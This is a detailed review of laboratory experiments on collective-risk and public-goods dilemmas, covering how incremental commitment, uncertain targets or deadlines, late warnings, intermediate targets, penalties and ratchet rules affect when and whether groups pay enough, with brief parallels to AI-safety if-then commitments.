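In the collective-risk dilemma, all players choose simultaneously in each round, and their payments are final. Other researchers have let players raise their payments in real time while watching one another, which is closer to the small instalments Schelling recommended. With this design, researchers can test whether it matters that payments are final.

In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) had groups of five play ten 90-second rounds of a game with no funding target. Each player had 50 tokens per round, and each token put in the group account paid a third of its value to every member. In some groups players could only raise their payments during a round, while in others they could also lower them. Payments held fairly steady over the ten rounds when players could only raise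 them, but declined when players could also lower them. Overall average payments did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

When withdrawals were possible, some players left large sums in the group account until the last few seconds of a round, then withdrew them. Kurzban and colleagues think these players were trying to lure others into paying. A visible payment is weak evidence of good faith if the player can still withdraw it.

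In a second experiment, Kurzban and colleagues showed players only the lowest or the highest current payment in their group. Groups did best when payments were final and players saw the lowest one. Players could then limit their risk by paying one token more than the minimum, waiting for the minimum to rise, and paying another. Three of the five groups in this condition reached 60% to 100% of the possible total in the later rounds, while the other two fell below 10%. In one of those two, a player who paid nothing in seven of the ten rounds kept the visible minimum at zero, which shows that one player can block this method for the whole group.

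Games in which a good is either provided or not support the same conclusion. In the earliest real-time experiments, groups with a fixed sum to reach provided more of the good when players could increase their payments but not reduce them. *Revocable commitments to public goods provision under the real‐time protocol of play* (Goren, 2004) studied all-or-nothing payments that players could withdraw at any time during a round. Players contributed considerably more than in a game with simultaneous choices, and their contributions did not fall with repetition. Contributions were higher still in an earlier experiment with irrevocable payments, reported in *Social loafing vs. social enhancement* (Goren, Kurzban and Rapoport, 2003), though other differences between the two experiments may have contributed to the gap.

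Being able to watch others also gives players a reason to wait. In *Network Architecture, Salience and Coordination*, Choi, Gale and colleagues (2008) gave three players one token each and three periods in which to pay it. Two tokens bought a good worth two tokens to every player, and payments were final. The researchers varied who could see whose payments. Players who could see someone else's payments tended to wait for that person to pay, while players who could be seen but could not see anyone else tended to pay early.

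To see why players pay early, suppose that in a group of three, player A can see whether player B has paid, and nobody can see anything else. If all three plan to pay nothing, B can do better by paying at once. A then sees that one more token will buy the good and that the third player has no reason to contribute it, so A pays. B gives up one token and gains two. This works because it is obvious that B should pay first and A should follow. Choi and colleagues found that groups coordinated badly in several arrangements where two players were in the same position, since neither could tell who should go first. In the standard collective-risk dilemma, all six players are in the same position.

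Several experiments have found smaller benefits or none. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, groups of four could change their payments either at any moment for ten minutes or only at ten fixed points. Continuous change helped less than it does in simpler dilemmas, apparently because the players had trouble coordinating. In *The voluntary provision of a public good with binding multi-round commitments* (2006), players could bind themselves to a minimum payment for the next five rounds, but the option did not raise average contributions. A binding promise for five rounds exposes a player to much more free-riding than one extra token does.

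He and Zhu (2023), in *Real-time monitoring in a public-goods game*, used a clock that steadily raised each player's payment until the player chose to stop, while the others watched. This raised contributions, but announcements alone did not. The pledges in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues appear to have worked better than those announcements, possibly because that game had a target. Once a group has a believable plan that adds up to exactly €120, a player who breaks a pledge risks their own savings, whereas a selfish player in a game without a target gains by breaking one.

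### Why groups fall short in the last rounds

Tavoni and colleagues describe a situation that shows how a group can fail at the very end. After nine rounds a group has paid €108 and needs €12 more. Four players pay €2 each, which leaves €4 for the other two. If each of those two has €22 left and the risk is 50%, one of them can expect the following winnings in euros:

| This player pays | The other pays €0 | The other pays €2 | The other pays €4 |
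|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| €2 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| €4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Paying €4 guarantees €18. Paying nothing earns €22 if the other player covers the shortfall, but if neither pays, each can expect only €11. A free-rider therefore has to guess correctly that the other player will give in, and if both players make that guess, the group misses the threshold.

There is good evidence that many players leave others to pay. In the control groups of Milinski and Innocenti, 65 of 180 players paid less than the fair share of £20 over the game. Across the whole experiment, groups with more such players missed the target more often. One control group with four of them reached the target only because the other two members paid £40 and £28. The player who paid £40 gave away everything and earned nothing from the game.

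Milinski and Innocenti call the low payers "extortioners" who force the others to make up the difference, which probably reads too much into the totals. If a group reaches £120 and some members paid less than £20, others must have paid more, whatever anyone intended. The label also covers both a determined free-rider and someone who paid £18. The stable differences between players are better evidence, since people who paid little in round 1 usually paid little overall.

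Fear of wasting money is a less convincing explanation for narrow failures at high risk. Suppose the group needs €8 in the last round, and two players with €22 left must each pay €4 to reach the target. At a 90% risk, paying is worthwhile for a player who sees at least a 2.5% chance that the other will pay. At a 50% risk, the chance must be at least 22%. Players who believe that the target is out of reach should also stop paying, which would make their group fail by a wide margin. That pattern fits many of the equal-start failures in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues better than it fits groups that ended with €113 out of €120.

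Some players may refuse to pay even when they see that paying is profitable, because they do not want to reward someone who has done less. In the table, a player who refuses to cover for a free-rider loses €7 but costs the free-rider €11. *Simultaneous and Sequential Contributions to Step-level Public Goods* gives direct evidence of this from a two-player game, in which the second player often punished a first player who had paid less than half of the target. Despite this punishment, letting one player go first made groups more successful overall.

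Tavoni and colleagues similarly conclude that poor players will not make up for inaction by the rich. However, poor players had little financial reason to do so. A poor player who paid €2 in each free round would end with €14 if the group succeeded, and would average the same €14 if everybody stopped paying after round 3. The poor players' refusal may have come from resentment, self-interest or both.

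When groups facing a high risk narrowly miss the threshold, the most plausible explanation is that players expect somebody else to close the gap and sometimes guess wrong. Resentment probably also makes some players less willing to step in. A group can fail without either of these if its members are willing to pay but cannot tell who should, as happened in the experiment by Choi and colleagues. None of these experiments separates the three explanations in the last rounds of a collective-risk dilemma.

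### Small samples and small stakes

Most of these experiments used only five or ten groups per condition. Five successes in ten groups is compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%, and finding no significant trend in only ten groups does not rule out a small delay. The 30 control groups of Milinski and Innocenti provide stronger evidence, and those groups paid late.

The players were mostly university students, and little money was at stake. Participants in Tavoni and colleagues' experiment earned €17.23 on average for about an hour, and those in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment earned about $20, half of it for turning up. Players were anonymous and would not have to deal with each other afterwards. Most of Tavoni's participants had been in at least three experiments before, so they were used to laboratories, but they had not necessarily played this game many times.

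Some of the payments also had benefits outside the game. Milinski and Innocenti used the money in the climate account to plant trees, and Tavoni and colleagues bought and cancelled permits to emit carbon dioxide. Players may have paid partly for those benefits, in which case the experiments overstate how much people would pay for the group's safety alone.

The games also leave out a common cause of procrastination, the delay between unpleasant effort and its benefits. In the laboratory, players receive all their winnings at the end of the session, so contributing €2 in round 1 doesn't reduce their income any sooner than contributing it in round 10. Kölle (2018) found that contributions to a public good did not change when costs and benefits were delayed equally. When early work must be done years before it brings any benefit, people may wait considerably longer than these players did.

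## Experiments with an unknown target, an unknown deadline or a late warning

In almost all the experiments described so far, players knew how much their group had to pay and when the game would end. People facing a real danger may know neither, or may learn halfway through that they need to do more than they thought. A company that starts work on safeguards when a test reveals a dangerous ability is much like the people who learn this late, so games with a late warning are the closest laboratory parallel to an if-then commitment.

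### Uncertain losses and uncertain targets

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared uncertainty about the size of the loss with uncertainty about the size of the target. The 400 students played in groups of ten, with a single round of payments. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the target, each member lost €15. With a target of 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6.

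Each version of the game had ten groups, and every value within a range was equally likely:

| Target (chips) | Loss per player | Average total | Groups sure to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss made little difference because paying was worthwhile at any loss in the range. Suppose nine players have bought 15 chips each and the target is 150. The tenth player can save €5.25 by buying none (the €6 price less the €0.75 the chips would have earned), but the group then misses the target and that player loses at least €10. A player who expects the others to pay should therefore pay too, so the players only have to coordinate.

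When the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip raised the chance of success by at most one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 that every chip earned, the buyer got back €0.20 for a chip that cost €1. But all ten members gained the same €0.20, so the chip was worth €2 to the group, and the group would have done best to buy 200. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not paying, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone paid.

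With an uncertain target and a known loss, 36% of players bought exactly ten chips, the number they could get cheaply, and 30% bought none. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding. The average proposal rose from 152 chips to 166 when the target became uncertain, but purchases fell by half. With the uncertain target, 82% of players bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the target was known.

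### How narrow the range has to be

The value of a chip depends on how wide the range is. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, one more chip within the range is worth

15/*W* + 0.05

euros to its buyer. That equals the €1 price of an expensive chip when *W* is about 15.8. In a narrower range, players should be able to coordinate, and in a wider one they should give up.

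Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of this line, all centred on 150 chips:

| Target (chips) | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 8 of 10 | 98% |
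| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Behaviour changed abruptly where the theory predicted. Widening the range by five chips at each end, from 145–155 to 140–160, stopped every group from reaching safety. The figure of four in ten for the narrowest range understates the groups' success a little, since it counts only those that bought enough chips to be certain of success. The other six had at least a 30% chance, and Hurlstone and colleagues later put the average chance across all ten groups at 75%.

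The 2014 paper's results for the known target and the widest range exactly match those from 2012, including the shares of players who kept their pledges. Both papers probably report the same groups. If so, the 2014 paper adds three new ranges but no independent replication of the original finding.

The position of the line also depends on the stakes. By the same formula, a loss of €150 per player would have moved it from about 16 chips to about 158, and even the widest range would have become a coordination problem. People therefore need to know a target precisely enough to make one more payment worthwhile, and no fixed percentage margin of error meets that condition in every case.

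### Unknown odds in a repeated game

In a one-round game, players must decide without seeing whether others are paying. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) used the standard ten-round game, except that groups that fell short were certain to lose 90% of their remaining money.

Ten groups knew that the target was €120. Ten others knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. The last ten knew the possible values but not the odds. For these groups, one participant had gone to another room and divided 52 balls among the 13 values without knowing what the balls were for, so the researchers did not know the odds either. Someone drew a ball after the game to set the target.

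| What the group knew | Average total | Range of totals | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | €121.20 | €120–126 | 10 of 10 |
| The odds of each target | €101.40 | €58–122 | 2 of 10 |
| Only the possible targets | €83.00 | €26–118 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that knew the odds did quite well on average. When the target may be as high as €240, each extra payment reduces the risk of failure only a little and leaves less money to protect. Dannenberg and colleagues calculate that such a group should pay €100 and accept a 54% chance of failure. The average group paid almost exactly that, while self-interested players would have paid at most €40 between them. Most of the drop from €121 to €101 was therefore a reasonable response to a worse situation. The greater problem was that totals varied widely, with some groups paying much less than was good for them.

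The uncertainty also affected the timing of payments. All three kinds of group paid nearly the same in the first round, averaging between €10.60 and €11.80. Payments then rose over the game if the target was known and fell if it was not. Dannenberg and colleagues found that when the target was uncertain, a group's first-round total predicted its later payments well, with correlations of 0.72 for known odds and 0.78 for unknown odds. The group that raised least paid €6 in the first round and €26 in total. Among groups with unknown odds, the one that raised most paid €14 in the first round and €118 in total.

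With a known target the correlation was −0.84, so groups that started slowly paid more later. This is partly arithmetic, because seven of the ten groups stopped at exactly €120, and a group that stops there must pay more later if it paid less at first. Knowing the total also makes a slow start less dangerous, because everyone can see how much is missing, whereas players with an uncertain target have only each other's behaviour to go by. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of players with unknown odds said they had paid less than planned because others had paid little, compared with 25% with known odds and 3% with a known target. These answers fit the idea that early payments encourage others, but as in the experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, the groups that paid more at first may simply have contained more generous people.

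### A warning halfway through

If uncertainty reduces payments, better information should raise them, even if it comes late. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment. Ten groups, described earlier, had a known target of $120. Thirty more groups of six began with a target that could be anything from $0 to $240. Before round 6, ten of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and ten that it lay between $108 and $132. The other ten received no warning.

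| What the group knew | Average total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101.40 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109.40 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124.20 | 61% |

Only the narrow warning, which placed the target within 10% of $120, clearly raised payments. They jumped in round 6 and were significantly higher over the second half than in groups without a warning. The rise in the chance of success, from 42% to 61%, was not statistically significant with ten groups of each kind. Luck may also account for a little of the difference, because the groups that later received the narrow warning had already paid somewhat more than the other uncertain groups in the first half, when all had the same information.

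The value of one more dollar explains why the wide warning did so little. Suppose a group is on course for $120 and its members pay equal shares, leaving each with $20. Another dollar raises a player's expected winnings by $0.75 if the range is $24 wide, but only $0.25 if it is $72 wide. Giving up that dollar costs the player $0.55, because they had an even chance of keeping all of it and would otherwise have kept a tenth. Paying more is therefore worthwhile only after the narrow warning, and only until the total reaches about $125. Groups given that warning raised nearly that much, $124.20.

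The groups could still miss the target. A total of $132 would have guaranteed success and left each player with $18, compared with expected winnings of about $13.65 at the average total. Only two of the ten groups contributed that much, although the average group was less than $2 per player short. They had enough time, because the six players could still pay up to $120 after the warning. Even a group with $50 at half-time needed $82 more to be certain of success.

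### A warning that the target is higher

The 2025 warning gave players more information about the target without changing its expected size. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2026), in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested a warning that the danger was closer than everyone had thought. In their experiment, 750 people in Britain played online in 150 groups of five. The other rules were the same as in 2025, except that players used tokens instead of dollars.

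Fifty of the groups began with a target between 50 and 150 tokens and then received a surprise before round 6. Half of these groups learned that the target now lay between 135 and 165, and the other half that it lay between 145 and 155. The expected target had therefore risen from 100 to 150. Hurlstone and colleagues compared them with groups that had faced a high target from the start, using a total of 150 tokens as the common measure of success:

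| What the group knew | Median total | Groups that raised 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 150 from the start | 152 | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| 100–200 throughout | 142 | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 140 | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 148 | 9 of 25 (36%) |

The paper reports these results as percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of groups. It also reports that 90% of the 25 groups with the 135–165 warning raised at least 100 tokens, which cannot be right, because 22 groups would be 88% and 23 would be 92%. The statistical test reported beside that figure fits 24 groups, or 96%.

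A high target is hard to reach even when players know it from the beginning. All 25 groups with a known target of 100 succeeded, compared with 16 of the 25 with a known target of 150. Players in a successful group keep an average of 20 tokens each with the lower target and 10 with the higher one. A group with the higher target can also tolerate fewer free-riders. As in the standard game at a 90% risk, a player should be willing to pay up to 36 of their 40 tokens for success. Three players can reach a target of 100 by paying about 33 each, even if the other two pay nothing. But if one player pays nothing toward a target of 150, the other four must pay 37.5 each, which is more than success is worth to them.

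Groups that received a warning also had to catch up. By half-time they had typically paid about 60 tokens, which was sensible for a target between 50 and 150. Five players paying up to 4 tokens each per round could add at most 100 tokens in the remaining five rounds, and they needed 90 of those to reach 150. The warning cut a group's slack, the most it can still pay minus what it still needs, from 60 tokens (for the expected target of 100) to 10. The group could still reach 150 only if players paid 2 tokens instead of 4 in at most five of the 25 remaining decisions. If one member stopped paying altogether, the other four could bring the total only to 140.

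Being certain of reaching the target was even harder. The group needed 95 more tokens if the target was between 145 and 155, and 105 if it was between 135 and 165, which was more than it could contribute.

These groups did respond strongly to the warning. If they had contributed about 60 tokens by half-time, the median totals imply that they paid roughly 80 to 88 of a possible 100 tokens afterwards. But most of that effort did little to protect them. A group that ended on 140 had a one-in-six chance of meeting a target between 135 and 165. Its members had 12 tokens left on average and could expect to keep 3 of them, compared with 2.8 if nobody had paid anything after the warning.

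The warnings may have helped groups reach the original expected target of 100 tokens. Twenty of the 25 groups that faced a range of 50–150 throughout raised that much, compared with 24 of 25 after the less precise warning and all 25 after the more precise one. The evidence is weak, since the difference was not significant for the less precise warning and was borderline for the more precise one. Reaching 100 tokens is also of little use to players who now need 150.

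### Better information and lost time

A late warning gives players better information when they are less able to act on it. The one-round experiments isolate the effect of information because players cannot run out of time. They show that a wide range of possible targets can make a group give up and that a narrow range can restore cooperation. The 2025 warning experiment shows that a warning halfway through the game can still help, provided it is precise and the group has enough slack.

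The 2026 experiment is harder to interpret. Of the groups that learned of the 145–155 range halfway through, 36% reached 150 tokens, compared with 64% of the groups that knew the target of 150 from the start. The groups that learned late had contributed less in the first half and still faced some uncertainty in the second. No group knew the narrow range from round 1, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from each cause. A gap that large would also arise by chance about one time in eleven.

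The 2025 results suggest that lost time may not explain the whole 28-point gap in the 2026 experiment. In the 2025 experiment, seven of the ten groups with the narrow warning raised $120, compared with nine of the ten that had known the target throughout. That gap of 20 percentage points is not much smaller, even though the 2025 groups had ample time to catch up. The comparison is rough because there were so few groups, but the uncertainty left after the warning could account for a good part of the failures in both experiments.

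Hurlstone and colleagues report that the proposals and pledges players announced rose sharply after the 2026 warnings but typically stayed below 150. Many groups therefore seem to have fallen short because they never planned to reach 150, though some players may have aimed lower because they thought it was too late.

The clearest sign of lost time is that a typical group could no longer guarantee its safety after the 135–165 warning, however much its members wanted to contribute. Groups that faced 100–200 throughout did about as well as the groups with a late warning. They had paid more in the first half but had worse information in the second, so the benefit of better information and the harm from a later start may roughly have cancelled out. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would have to give the same narrow range to different groups at different times, for instance before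 rounds 1, 4, 6 and 8.

Players in both experiments also did not know that a warning might come. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that people who expected one might respond better when it arrived, or might fall into wishful thinking. They might also wait for it before contributing much, which would leave them more to make up afterwards.

### Unknown deadlines

Players may instead know the target but not how long they have to reach it. The simulations described earlier suggested that people should pay early if a loss could come at an unpredictable time. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar idea with students in Brussels. Some groups played the standard game at a 90% risk, with exactly ten rounds. For others, the game had a one-in-three chance of ending after each round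 from round 8 onwards, decided by a virtual die. In the most uncertain version, the chance was one in five after each round from round 6 onwards. Players knew that all three versions lasted ten rounds on average.

The average length of the game is a poor guide to how long a group can safely take. A group that pays 12 units per round needs all ten rounds to reach the target, but the chance that the game lasts that long is 44% if it can end as early as round 8 and 41% if it can end as early as round 6. To be sure of finishing in time, a group must pay 15 units per round in the first case and 20 in the second, out of a possible 24.

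Players paid earlier when the deadline was uncertain, and the more uncertain it was, the more they paid in the first five rounds. Successful groups with a fixed deadline typically reached the target only in the last round, while those with an uncertain deadline reached it by about round 8. That was early enough if the game could not end before then, but in the most uncertain version there was a 36% chance that it would.

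| Deadline | Groups that reached the target | Players in successful groups who paid less than 20 | Exactly 20 | More than 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 10 | 8 of 12 | 19% | 44% | 38% |
| Uncertain from round 8 | 9 of 14 | 24% | 31% | 44% |
| Uncertain from round 6 | 7 of 15 | 31% | 19% | 50% |

Earlier payment did not make more groups succeed. The success rate was lowest with the most uncertain deadline, but Fernández Domingos and colleagues found no significant difference between the three versions. With only 12 to 15 groups in each, they could have missed a moderate one. Uncertainty gave players a reason to hurry but also reduced the number of rounds they could count on.

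Players also split the cost less equally. In successful groups, the share of players who paid exactly half of their money fell from 44% with a fixed deadline to 19% with the most uncertain one. When the game may end at any moment, players who want to be safe have to pay quickly, without waiting to see whether everyone else will contribute. Players who are willing to gamble can then leave the paying to them.

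Successful groups with an uncertain deadline had some protection against this, because their members tended to pay more after the others had paid more and less after the others had paid less. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found no clear pattern of this kind in groups with a fixed deadline or in groups that failed. Matching each other's payments may help a group succeed, or it may only be easier to keep doing in a group where most people are already paying.

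## Experiments with intermediate targets, rising minimums and rewards for paying early

An uncertain deadline made players pay earlier but did not make more groups succeed, and other remedies for delay have mostly had the same result in games with a target. Paying earlier helps a group reach its target only if it raises the total, for instance by encouraging other players to pay or by leaving time to make up for those who drop out. A group that has paid a lot by half-time looks safe, but if its members will pay £112 between them on any schedule, they will miss a target of £120.

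Researchers have tested some remedies only in games without a target, where every extra payment does the same amount of good. Those experiments can show whether a rule raises total payments, but not whether it stops groups from narrowly missing a target.

### An intermediate target at half-time

An intermediate target is part of the full target that the group must pay by an earlier round. The nearest counterpart in AI policy is a graduated trigger, a series of lower triggers that each require part of the safeguards. Milinski and others tested an intermediate target in their 2011 experiment, in which 57 groups of six had ten rounds to raise €120.

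Each player in this game started with an operating fund and an endowment. They paid €0, €2 or €4 per round from the operating fund and kept whatever was left in it, even if the group missed the target. They could not spend the endowment, but had a 90% chance of losing it if the group missed the target. Rich players started with €40 in the operating fund and an endowment of €60, while poor players started with €20 and €30.

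About half of the groups also had to raise €60 by the end of round 5. If they didn't, each of the last five rounds carried a 20% chance of an event that cost every member 10% of both sums. A group that missed the intermediate target therefore had about a two-in-three chance of suffering at least one event. The share of groups that reached €120 was:

| Members of the group | Final target only | With an intermediate target |
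|---|---|---|
| Six rich players | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Three rich and three poor | About 60% of 12 | Two thirds of 12 |
| Six poor players | 0 of 8 | 3 of 9 |

The intermediate target greatly changed when groups paid. Payments in all three kinds of group peaked in round 5 and then dropped. They recovered later in the rich and mixed groups but stayed low in the poor ones. Almost all of the mixed groups and about 60% of the poor groups had raised €60 by the halfway point, significantly more than without the intermediate target.

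Final success changed much less. The rich groups could not improve because they all succeeded without the intermediate target. In the mixed groups, the difference between 60% and two thirds is one group, and even its direction is doubtful, because the paper also reports five failed mixed groups with the intermediate target and four without it, which would make the target slightly harmful. The poor groups did better with the intermediate target, but a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five.

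Poor groups had little to gain from success. A poor player who paid an equal share of €20 used up the whole operating fund and kept the €30 endowment. The same player could expect €23 if nobody paid. A rich player could expect €80 from success and €46 if nobody paid. Poor groups also had no money to spare, since their six operating funds of €20 added up to exactly the €120 target. If a poor group missed the intermediate target and an event struck before it had finished paying, it could no longer reach the final target.

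The mixed groups that failed came closer to the final target when they also had an intermediate one, raising €113 on average instead of €97.20. Their members each spent about €2.60 more but still faced the same 90% chance of losing their endowments.

The intermediate target did affect who paid. In the mixed groups with an intermediate target, the rich players paid more in the first five rounds when the poor players paid less, which closed the gap. In the mixed groups without one, there was no clear relation between what rich and poor players paid. Milinski's team concluded that a near-term link between climate risks and efforts to prevent them is necessary but not sufficient for successful negotiations. The experiment does not show that the link is necessary, because every rich group and more than half of the mixed groups succeeded with only a final target.

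### Repeated targets and penalties

In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti gave 60 groups, in addition to the 30 control groups described earlier, intermediate targets of £24 by round 2, £48 by round 4, £72 by round 6 and £96 by round 8, before a final target of £120. A group that paid the fair share of £12 per round would meet each intermediate target exactly. If a group fell short, every member lost the same amount, regardless of how much each had paid. In half of these groups the penalty was always £1. In the other half it was £1 the first time, then £4, £8 and £16.

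Avoiding the penalties should have cost nothing for a group that meant to reach £120, since money paid towards an intermediate target also counted towards the final one. Most groups missed at least one anyway. The counts that Milinski and Innocenti report work out as follows:

| | Constant penalty | Rising penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that met all four intermediate targets | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
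| Intermediate targets missed, out of 120 | 45 | 32 |
| Average loss per player | £1.50 | £6.30 |

Payments came in bursts. Groups with the constant penalty paid more than £12 on average only in rounds 2 and 6, just before a possible loss, and cut back immediately after each. Groups with the rising penalty paid more than £12 on average in rounds 3, 4, 6 and 8, and their payments fell sharply in the last two rounds.

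An intermediate target is itself a small threshold game, so it brings back the problem of who should pay. A player who closes a £2 gap to avoid a £1 penalty loses £1, unless they would have had to pay that £2 later anyway. Once the penalty is £4, closing the gap is worthwhile even for a selfish player who expects nobody else to do it. This roughly fits the results for the groups with the rising penalty, where thirteen groups missed the first intermediate target but only six or seven missed each of the later ones.

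Milinski and Innocenti report that groups reached the final target about equally often in all three versions of the game.

One reason is that the penalties used up money that groups needed later. Six players start with £240 between them and have to pay £120, so they can lose at most £20 each and still reach the final target. Missing the last two intermediate targets under the rising penalty costs each player £24. All four groups that missed both failed to reach the final target.

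A penalty can also discourage a group that could still succeed. A selfish player facing a 90% risk of losing their remaining money should be willing to pay up to 90% of it to save the rest. Someone who has paid £16 by the end of round 8 has £24 left, so their limit is £21.60. If the group then incurs the £16 penalty, that player has £8 left and the limit falls to £7.20.

Milinski and Innocenti write that some groups had raised only £94 or £96 by round 8 and could no longer reach the target. This could be true of a group with £94 that had suffered heavy losses, but not of a group with £96, which had met the fourth intermediate target and needed £24 more. Even if that group had missed the first three intermediate targets, its members still had £66 between them and could pay the £24 in two rounds. Groups with £96 must have stopped for some other reason.

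The penalties may not have caused the four failures either. At least nine control groups failed without penalties, and a group that misses several intermediate targets probably contains many reluctant players. The penalties may also have caused some groups to fail and helped others succeed, leaving the success rate unchanged.

Milinski and Innocenti explain the result by the number of persistent free-riders in each group. Players' payments in round 1 predicted their totals fairly well in both versions with penalties, as in the control groups. Over the game, 65 of 180 players paid less than £20 with the constant penalty and 60 did with the rising one, about as many as in the control groups. Other players made up most of the shortfall, except in groups with four or five of these low payers, where too few others were left to do so. In the penalty groups, more than 40% of the players who paid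 at least their fair share paid exactly £20, so they were not covering for anyone.

The experiment's penalties fell equally on everyone in the group. A free-rider whose group missed an intermediate target by £2 lost no more than the player who had paid the most. The experiment therefore didn't test the claim in the Max Planck Society's press summary, *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026), that free-riders are a fixed type whom nobody can discipline. A penalty on only the players who had fallen behind might have worked differently.

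The threat of penalties also led some successful groups to pay more than they needed to. Among groups that overshot the final target by at least £2, the average surplus was £4.60 in the control version, £6.77 with the constant penalty and £8.57 with the rising one. Players apparently paid extra in case others held back. Overpaying costs less than narrowly missing the target, but the average player still took home noticeably less under the rising penalty than in the control groups.

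### Early payments that count for more

A group can also reward early payment instead of punishing delay. Simulated players paid earlier when the common pool earned enough interest. *Threshold Public Good Games with Temporal Contribution Dynamics* (Wicker, 2025) tested a similar incentive with 300 people at Tilburg University, in 60 groups of five. Each player had 36 units and could pay up to 4 per round for nine rounds. A group that raised less than 90 units had a 70% chance of losing everything it had kept.

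In half of the groups, every unit counted the same. In the other half, a unit counted as 1.5 in the first three rounds, 1 in the next three and 0.5 in the last three. A player who paid 2 units every round contributed 18 towards the target under either rule. But under the weighted rule, if everyone paid the maximum of 4 in each of the first three rounds, the group reached 90 after spending 60, and each player kept 24 units instead of 18.

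The weights also made delay riskier. A group that paid nothing for three rounds could still add 120 units under equal weights, leaving a slack of 30, but at most 90 under the early weights, leaving no slack.

| Group average, in units | Equal weights | Early payments count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in rounds 1–3 | 27.7 | 38.4 |
| Paid in rounds 4–6 | 27.3 | 24.2 |
| Paid in rounds 7–9 | 25.8 | 16.1 |
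| Total paid | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Total counted towards the target | 80.8 | 89.9 |
| Groups that reached the target | 16 of 30 (53%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Average earnings per player | 13.1 | 14.9 |

The figures for the middle rounds, and for the total paid with early weights, follow from the other averages that Wicker reports.

Players understood the incentive from the start. In round 1, only 2% of those with early weights paid nothing, compared with 9% of those with equal weights, and the average payment was 2.6 units instead of 1.9. Over the whole game, however, the groups with early weights spent slightly less. They responded to the reward by paying earlier, and the weights made those early payments count for more.

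The difference in success was three groups out of 30, and a gap of that size would arise by chance more often than not. The gain in earnings is also uncertain. It is significant in Wicker's rank-based test, but the two averages differ by only about one standard error. Wicker's separate figures for expected earnings are too high because Wicker assumes that players in failed groups keep 70% of their savings on average, when the rules give them only a 30% chance of keeping anything.

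The remedy seems to have left failed groups closer to the target, as with the mixed groups in the 2011 experiment. With equal weights, the 14 failed groups must have averaged about 70 units or less, because the successful groups had at least 90 and the overall average was only 80.8. With early weights, the totals varied so little that the 11 failed groups must have averaged at least 81.

### Rules against lowering a payment

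A ratchet rule keeps payments from falling or, in a stricter version, makes them rise every round, without using rewards or penalties. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, each country must make a new pledge every five years, and each pledge must be more ambitious than the last.

The weakness of such rules is that people may start low to avoid a long commitment. In the standard collective-risk dilemma, a ratchet rule would commit a player who opens with 2 units to paying at least 20 over ten rounds, and a player who opens with 4 to paying everything they have. Economists call this response the ratchet effect, and first studied it among workers and factory managers who held back output to keep their quotas from rising.

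Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, describe a Japanese regulation that required televisions sold in a future year to be at least as energy-efficient as the best product on sale in a base year. According to a study they cite, manufacturers responded by holding back the efficiency of their products so that they could keep selling less efficient ones.

Gallier and Sturm tested the effect with 85 groups of four in Magdeburg. Players received 100 units in each of five rounds and could keep them or pay them into a public good that had no target. A selfish player would pay 15 units per round, while the group did best if everyone paid 90. Some groups had no ratchet, some could not lower their payments, and some had to raise them every round.

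The experiment by Gallier and colleagues, whose simulation had left open how much people would pay at first under a ratchet rule, also used groups of four, 100 units per round, five rounds and no target. In some of its 92 groups, players decided once per round how much to pay. In others, they could spread their payment for each round over five decisions. The average payments per player, in units, were:

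| Experiment | Rule | Round 1 | Round 5 | Average of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallier and Sturm | No ratchet | 52.1 | 36.5 | 44.9 |
| | Payments may not fall | 23.4 | 39.2 | 31.8 |
| | Payments must rise | 22.6 | 37.7 | 30.2 |
| Gallier and colleagues, one decision per round | No ratchet | 46.4 | 11.1 | 31.5 |
| | Payments may not fall | 20.9 | 35.6 | 28.7 |
| Gallier and colleagues, five decisions per round | No ratchet | 67.8 | 52.1 | 59.5 |
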